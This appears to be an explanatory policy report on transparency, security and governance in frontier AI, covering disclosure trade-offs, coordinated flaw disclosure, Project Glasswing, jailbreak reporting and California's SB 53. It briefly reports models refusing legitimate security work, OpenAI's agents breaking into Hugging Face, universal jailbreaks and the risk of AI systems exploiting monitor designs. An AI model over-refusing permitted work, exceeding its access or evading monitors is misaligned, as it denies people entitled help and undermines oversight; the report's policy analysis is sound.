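# Transparency, Security and Global Governance in Frontier AI Development

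## What safety, security, transparency and global governance mean in practice

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Only people inside these companies know how they trained their models, what the models can do without restrictions, how often the safeguards fail and what staff use the models for. Outsiders need some of this information to judge whether the companies are developing AI safely. Some of it, including some that outsiders need, would also help a thief, a hacker, a commercial rival or a hostile state.

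### The four terms

Safety means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. Day to day, this means testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, training it to refuse, building filters to catch what the training missed, and monitoring what the model does when it works alone.

Security means protecting models, secrets and other systems from theft and attack. The main asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Security staff limit which employees can reach the weights and look for insiders who might leak them. Safety depends on security because a thief can run a stolen model without the filters its developer placed around it. "National security" refers instead to the interests of a state, which may or may not coincide with keeping a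 particular model safe.

Global governance covers the rules, institutions and information channels that states use to manage AI jointly, with or without a treaty. Most of it so far is modest. The American and British testing institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to give some information to the public and more detail to trusted recipients such as their home governments.

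Transparency means giving specified information to a specified recipient. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer should disclose and to whom. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also ask when, and in how much detail, a developer should disclose its use of models inside the company. If a company reported what share of its computing goes to internal models, outsiders could better estimate how fast it is automating its own research. The exact figure would also interest competitors, so Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a rough summary and giving the precise figure to regulators, or to third parties who sign a confidentiality agreement. The company could also tell auditors how a new model relates to its older ones, then tell the public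 after a short delay.

A disclosure can be much less useful simply because it comes late. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information about the safety tests, as the AI news site Transformer reported in *We need to know what's happening with AI*. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests.

A company can also be open by one measure and closed by another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are their published accounts of how they assess and manage severe risks. xAI shared the top score for public transparency, 75%, but got 10% for describing its internal governance. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other companies. Companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download,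 are not necessarily open in other ways. Among these companies, Stanford University (2025) rated IBM and AI21 Labs as very transparent, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as quite opaque.

Audiences differ in what disclosures they can use. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 400 people in which 28% of ordinary users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 56 policymakers took part and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts. The gap is still plausible, since technical staff write most transparency documents for technical readers.

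### Who holds the information and who wants it

Developers start with nearly all the information about their models. Third-party evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer who test its models or examine its practices. Several developers have given access to METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own. Companies can restrict such access or do without evaluators, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* in November 2026.

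The UK and US governments each have an institute that tests AI models, but neither institute can order a company to do anything. The UK's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, in the Department of Commerce, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had earlier reported that AISI had nearly six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff.

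Regulators have more leverage. California's Office of Emergency Services, under the state's frontier AI law SB 53, and the European Union's AI Office can receive non-public reports from developers. The White House and the US security agencies influence what American testers publish and who abroad may use an American model. The Chinese government has authority over a competing group of developers. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the White House has answered calls for a slowdown by arguing that China would gain from it.

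Most states have no frontier developer. Their citizens use the models and would suffer from an accident, but their officials have no domestic company to question. These officials depend on what developers publish, what allies share, and any conditions they can attach to sales in their own market.

### The kinds of information at stake

| Information | Who needs it | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
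| Model weights | Researchers who study a model's inner workings | Thieves and hostile states, who could run the model without safeguards |
| Training methods and data | Copyright holders; researchers who trace a flaw to its source; regulators | Rivals who want to copy the method; attackers who want to plant bad data |
| Safeguard details | Evaluators who check whether the safeguards hold; developers with similar ones | Attackers looking for a way around them |
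| Test results | The public, customers, and officials who prepare defences | Attackers choosing a tool; rivals tracking progress |
| Incidents | Victims, regulators, and developers whose systems could fail likewise | Attackers who could repeat the method before a fix |
| Internal use | Regulators and evaluators, since risky work may start before any public release | Rivals who want to copy the workflow |
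| Computing capacity | Governments that estimate the pace of progress or check an agreed limit | Rivals and hostile states planning their own build-up |

Weights are the simplest entry in the table. Few outsiders need a copy, and nobody can call back a stolen one.

Safeguards are harder to be open about, because the people best able to find their weaknesses need the details. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. He probably could not have found them from a public summary. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without exposing a specific weakness. The design of a monitor that catches violations is more sensitive, and both human attackers and AI systems with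 goals their developers did not intend could exploit that information.

Whether to share test results depends largely on how detailed they are. Transformer argued that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to hear immediately. They need to know that the ability exists and how far it goes, but very few of them need the route itself. Incidents call for a similar judgment. Both other companies and attackers could learn from the method OpenAI's agents used to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

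Apart from any hacking risk, publishing figures on internal use and computing could set off a race, because a company that sees a rival move computing power into automated research may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues give this as one reason to share some figures only with regulators.

### Three conflicts

CAISSI's recent history shows how disclosure and security conflict. Developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards so that its staff can measure the models' capabilities. The centre, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It also published some of its findings. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials then told it to stop publishing while they carried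 out a new executive order. Testing continued, so the government could still learn about the models, but less of that information reached the public.

In August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to see how disclosing the starting date would help an attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations complained that developers, Congress, allies and the public were struggling to assess how rigorous or fair the process was.

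National control conflicted with international sharing when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that a foreign government's testers at AISI had helped examine. According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for the models, a published report on their capabilities, tests and safeguards, lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by its American counterpart.

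A developer that wants to prove it is keeping a rule may have to reveal information it would rather keep confidential. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a real competitive cost. To help create a common yardstick, it published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better), despite the figure's "competitive sensitivity". This gave rivals useful information about OpenAI but no proof, because they would need access to the models to check the figure. The problem is worse between hostile states, because monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that an adversary can exploit.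 This is known as the transparency-security trade-off.

### Security reasons and other reasons for secrecy

Companies often give several reasons for secrecy at once. Smith and colleagues list competitive advantage, intellectual property, and exposure to lawsuits or bad publicity, alongside claims about safety, security and privacy. These reasons are worth separating because they justify different amounts of secrecy.

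If publishing information would help an attacker, it makes sense to tell fewer people, or to wait until somebody has fixed the flaw it exposes. If it would help a competitor, developers can still give it to a regulator that can keep it safe. xAI has used a commercial argument, trade secrets, to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data, as Hattingh (2026) describes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. The same argument could weaken safety laws. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) warned that developers might invoke trade secrets to avoid accountability under laws that require them to publish their safety protocols.

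Avoiding embarrassment is the weakest reason for keeping findings confidential, but it has some merit. A company that must publish whatever it finds may look less hard for problems, and Charnock and colleagues think that a confidential review can make it more candid. They concede that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate, but finding such practices is the regulator's job.

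Governments also have mixed motives. The officials who silenced CAISSI had a plausible security concern, because models such as Mythos can carry out cyberattacks. But according to the Hindustan Times' sources, some officials thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies were using the order to gain more influence over model evaluation. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more without the reports or a specific reason for withholding them.

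### The California Report's principles

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three research leaders for advice on what the state should do instead. In the resulting report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues name five values that transparency may compromise. Disclosure can reveal personal data, expose vulnerabilities and give away trade secrets. A duty to report may also amount to compelled speech, which the US Constitution limits, and the paperwork may slow innovation.

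Bommasani and colleagues' central claim is that the industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which any gain in one value requires a loss in another. Companies could therefore disclose much more while sacrificing little or nothing. On security, the researchers think developers can safely publish general details about risks, but that anyone reporting a specific vulnerability should first warn those who can fix it. They see little harm to trade secrets in publishing what competitors already know, and would have companies share more sensitive material with the government if the government can protect it. They also address the burden on innovation, noting that companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

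The evidence for this optimism is suggestive. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the report draws on, major developers' average openness scores were 47% for risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for their models' effects in the world. According to Smith and colleagues, the average overall score had fallen by 17 points by 2025. Low scores mean that developers have plenty left to publish, but they don't measure how much of it would be harmless to publish.

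Bommasani and colleagues consider general information about risks safe to publish, especially where other models have already demonstrated the risk. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability cannot rely on that reasoning, because just knowing that the capability is possible may help an attacker.

Some scholars object instead that disclosure achieves too little. They fear "transparency washing", in which organisations pursue transparency without making more substantive changes. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure alone does not repair harm or prevent it from recurring. They recommend publishing information to everyone where possible, so that journalists, researchers and civic groups can act on it. They also recommend planning how to analyse the information and use it in later decisions. This planning is easy to neglect. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading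 AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration did not say how it would monitor them. According to the Associated Press, it still had not done so in November.

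## When to disclose flaws and dangerous capabilities

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds a specific vulnerability warn those who can fix it before telling the public. This is standard practice in computer security, where most flaws can be fixed. But some dangerous knowledge has no fix, and in those cases warning the likely victims first does them little good.

### How true information can cause harm

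The usual term for this problem is "information hazard", coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

He sorts these hazards into many types, a few of which are especially important for AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such details, because a capable team can work them out from the general idea. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a danger that is already in the open literature. An attacker has many options to search through, so a list of what experts fear most saves a lot of time.

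A developer can create a hazard just by announcing what its model can do. But if it says nothing, defenders don't know that they need to prepare. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may also infer that it is valuable.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the information does more good than harm. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. His paper catalogues possible harms but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. Anyone deciding whether to publish a particular finding needs a way to compare how much it would help attackers and defenders.

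### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a method for comparing how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back the largest version in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called this "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders had to study the threat to counter it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were borrowing too freely from a field where flaws are unusually easy to fix.

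To judge how much a publication would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without it. If attackers are as expert as the researchers, publishing gives them little. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that another group will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in the field could give it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

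The harm from disclosure also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The form of the publication shifts this range. A ready-made tool helps amateurs, while a deep theoretical insight mainly helps experts who were already close to discovering it. Defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, can help attackers too.

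Defenders may also know about the problem already, or be unable to use the information. If the information is new and usable, its value depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how quickly and cheaply it can spread.

Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates deliver it to users, and a website's owner can fix the site for all its visitors at once. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, since that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw after the patch therefore does little damage, and there is not much benefit in keeping it secret for years.

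Some biological knowledge can be more useful for attack than for defense. Research on how to make a new virus could help people who develop vaccines, but some viruses are extremely hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. If nobody can develop a vaccine or treatment in reasonable time, the research loses most of its defensive value but remains just as useful to an attacker. Even a good vaccine takes time to manufacture and give to people. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build defenses such as bunkers.

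A known fix can also be too expensive to adopt widely. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace master-key systems one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI misuse would often resemble the master-key case. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software might detect fake voices, but somebody would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the benefits of openness beyond security, such as letting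 outsiders hold AI companies to account, so harm to security alone would not settle whether to publish.

Six years later, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models because the models can find and exploit software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe were most optimistic about disclosure in this area, but their optimism depended on patches arriving quickly.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has arranged such disclosures since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). The usual steps are:

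1. **Finding.** A researcher, or increasingly an AI model, finds a suspected flaw. Someone then confirms that it is real, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists.
2. **Private report.** The finder sends the details to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can tell all of them.
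3. **Embargo.** The finder keeps the flaw out of public view, usually for up to 90 days from discovery, but may still warn affected parties privately.
4. **Fix.** The maintainers write, test and release a patch. If they finish early, the finder normally waits about 45 days after the patch comes out, so that users have time to install it.
5. **Publication.** The maintainers or the finder publish an advisory that describes the flaw. Users who have not updated learn that they should, and other researchers can study the mistake.

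Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the source for the time limits on disclosing flaws, and describes them as a longstanding convention of the software industry. A deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw quickly. Without one, a company could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely and its customers would never find out.

OpenAI researchers used one of the company's cybersecurity models to find two flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and reported them. By the time of OpenAI's account, Google had fixed one, so OpenAI could mention it, but the other was still under embargo.

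### How long an embargo should last

An embargo works only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding it independently. The chance that they miss it for 13 weeks, or roughly 90 days, is 0.98¹³, or about 77%, so they have about a 23% chance of finding it before the embargo ends. In general, if the weekly chance is *p* and the embargo lasts *n* weeks, the chance that attackers find the flaw before it ends is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

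| Length of embargo | Prior discovery at 2% a week | Prior discovery at 10% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4% | 19% |
| 4 weeks | 8% | 34% |
| 6 weeks | 11% | 47% |
| 13 weeks | 23% | 75% |

If AI tools raise the weekly chance from 2% to 10%, an embargo that used to be fairly safe will usually fail. To bring the risk back down to 23%, the embargo would have to be shortened to about two and a half weeks. The formula assumes the chance is the same every week, but attackers with a new model might find many flaws in the first few days and few after that.

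The higher rate at which attackers find flaws does not by itself justify publishing sooner, because publishing a flaw before there is a patch raises the chance that attackers know about it to 100%. Even if they have a 10% chance of finding it each week, there is a 25% chance that they still haven't found it after 13 weeks. Early publication makes sense if users can protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, or if publicity gets the maintainers to work faster. Otherwise, the higher rate mainly means that each week spent on the fix has become more dangerous.

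AI can also speed up the fixing of flaws. Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they could work this quickly mostly because they were repairing their own code. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often depends on volunteers instead. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that serious flaws found by its Mythos model took two weeks on average to patch, but most of those it had reported were still unpatched, so the true average will probably be longer.

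A single shorter disclosure deadline would put the most pressure on developers with the fewest resources. A company that can update its customers' software automatically could manage with a few weeks. For a project run by three volunteers, the same limit would mostly lead to the publication of flaws they hadn't had time to fix.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic placed an entire model under a form of embargo. It had found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model to the public, it gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had comparable tools. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple,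 Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including healthcare, energy and communications providers. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). In August Anthropic made a successor, Mythos 5, available for scanning code in one of its security products. The product's customers receive the model's results but cannot use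 the model directly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains.

In September, OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the company's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

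Full access went first to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other approved defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for authorised defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

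By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic didn't say how many of these the partners had fixed in total, but it said Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75.

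Critics have since focused mainly on the open-source figures. Anthropic's public record for 2 November lists 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The comparison is too harsh, because the larger number includes everything the model flagged. Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or possible vulnerability as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a more useful breakdown. Of the 7,349 findings Anthropic had listed individually, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Of the rest, 4,866 were with maintainers, 193 were waiting to be sent to them, and 217 were fixed. By this count, maintainers had fixed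 about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

The 4% figure is probably an underestimate. Some maintainers patch flaws without publishing an advisory, and Garrity himself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on its list. But there would have to be many times more fixes to keep up with the reports. Between early September and early November, the list gained 4,613 findings and only 15 fixes.

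Checking the findings takes a lot of work too. In October Anthropic said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, and it launched a tool that let maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He and his colleagues had assessed 34 of them, rejecting 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirming six as low severity and leaving nine undecided.

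Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real contradicts this less than it seems to, because the company counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many new problems the maintainers would want to hear about.

The number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If he is right, more than a fifth of the listed findings had another finder, and long embargoes are riskier than they used to be. But Anthropic updates the list in occasional large batches, which may partly explain the sudden jump. The figures also don't show whether any of the other finders were attackers.

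Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that private reporting worked and most users were safe by the time attackers learned of the flaws. Because Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws, outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is better.

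OpenAI's figures, from before Astra's release, are smaller but more encouraging. Its programme found 858 issues in 41 open-source projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers accepted 143, or one for every six issues. Supplying a tested patch with the report leaves maintainers less to do, which may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results. OpenAI also worked on far fewer projects.

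#### Defenders without access

Giving selected defenders early access leaves everyone else waiting. The most common practical complaint is that models refuse legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. In response, OpenAI released a more permissive model, but only to defenders it had vetted. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for defensive work.

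Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the expansion of Glasswing was a good move. But in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she doubted how much it would help organisations with fewer resources, which often struggle to install patches. She also asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI should set the terms of these partnerships and decide whom to invite. Governments and industry have traditionally run such arrangements together.

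OpenAI argues that advanced defensive abilities should not be concentrated in a few hands. Its refusal to name Astra's first testers makes it hard to judge how well it follows that principle. The refusal may be for security, since thieves could use a list of testers to work out where to look for access. But OpenAI could publish its selection criteria and the number of testers by sector and country at little risk.

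### Flaws in the models themselves

One kind of flaw in AI models is the jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They argue that outsiders who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them.

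These flaws should suit coordinated disclosure well by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. A developer can change the safeguards for every user at once when a model runs on its own servers, but not for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although one fix may leave many other jailbreaks working. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined.

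Reporting channels vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has an unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, which anyone can use without such an agreement. It opened this channel after the US government cut off access to the model in June 2026. Researchers who use it can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, since biological jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous than cyber ones.

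Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks require long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

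#### Non-disclosure agreements and legal risk

Some confidentiality is justified, because a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. But Anthropic's agreement for its weapons-related programme also covers flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. In effect, these are embargoes with no end date, and they leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who refuses to sign must either publish the jailbreak or keep quiet.

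Researchers who do report may face legal trouble, because trying to get harmful output from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith and follow certain rules. This promise, called a safe harbour, may not apply to jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programmes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear safe harbours for third-party evaluators. To be useful, these would need to protect against account bans as well as lawsuits, since a researcher without an account can't continue testing. They would also need precise rules, or an attacker could later claim to have been doing research.

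Developers also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company may therefore be safer in court if it never acknowledges a report. A safe harbour for researchers would not change that incentive, but a duty to acknowledge and assess serious reports would make ignoring them risky too.

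#### A shared reporting system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Companies currently grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play them down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want the criteria published and a way to appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic had already published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its Glasswing partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to help extend the work to other catastrophic risks.

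In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, tell every affected developer at the same time and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay them a reward from a fund the developers provide, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a step in this direction in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends them.

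A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the details of each jailbreak once the developers had what they needed. Any instructions for biological or chemical weapons that a model produced should stay secret even after the developer repairs the safeguard, because they remain as dangerous as before. The developer can still tell the public that the safeguard failed and how many days the repair took.

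## Public safety reports and what companies may withhold

Public disclosure of a failed safeguard is usually voluntary. Safety frameworks and system cards were also voluntary in the United States until California passed SB 53 in September 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish safety documents, but they may redact parts of them. How much the public learns depends on how specific the documents have to be and whether anyone checks what a company has removed.

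### What California makes companies publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, gives these definitions. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that SB 53 covers any developer whose models people in California can use, wherever the company has its offices. Only a handful of models had crossed the computing threshold by mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

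The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

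A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

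Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety information. That would have violated SB 53 if the law had been in force and the model met its computing threshold.

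A model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report, because that requirement applies when the developer makes the model available to someone else. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need them.

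### Redactions and the unredacted copy

Before publishing a document, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe what kind of information is missing and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

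SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to read the unredacted text during the five years the company must keep it. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, by arguing that an unnecessary redaction made the published document unlawful. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that the company had removed too much, and the best evidence of that would be in the redacted text.

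A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

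These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. Even for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but are not named in the penalty clause.

The advocacy group ARI thinks weak verification of compliance is a bigger problem than the size of the fines. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check this, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

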